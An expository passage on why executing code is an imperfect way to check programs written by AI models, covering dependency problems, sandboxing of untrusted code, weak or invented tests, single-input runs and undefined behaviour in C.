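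Much real code won't run as it stands. According to Liu, Lu and colleagues, most programs on GitHub depend on inputs, files or packages that are hard to obtain at scale. Meta solved this problem for more than 35,000 snapshots of software projects, but needed an AI agent to install the dependencies and a second system that reused the projects' own build instructions. Some programs also take too long to run. Maimon and colleagues mention a benchmark for machine-learning agents where a run can take nine hours.

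Running unknown code can also be dangerous because it may delete files or send data elsewhere. Li and colleagues warn that their system runs whatever the model writes as though it were harmless. Lee and Huang blocked network access, restricted access to files and stopped each run after five seconds. They recommend stronger isolation for real use.

Running a program shows what it does, but checking the result requires knowing what it should do. In CodeSIM's experiments, the score fell by 9.3 points when a model invented extra tests with exact expected outputs. SolidCoder instead checks general properties, for example that a rotated list has the same length and items as the original. Such checks can miss bugs, because a wrong answer such as [2, 3, 1] passes if it has the right length and items.

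A run also covers only one input, so many successful runs can still miss an exception to a claim about all inputs, though a single failing run disproves it. In the version of the four-pass example that stops at an input `n`, `s` first goes above 2 when `n` is 5, so runs with `n` from 1 to 4 would not show that it can.

If `n` is -1, the loop has no normal way to stop, because `i` starts at 0 and only goes up. Someone who runs the program sees only that it hasn't finished yet, and can find out why by reading the code.

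A single run also cannot show that a C expression has undefined behaviour. A program containing `a = a++ + ++a` may well run and print a number, even though the language leaves the result undefined.
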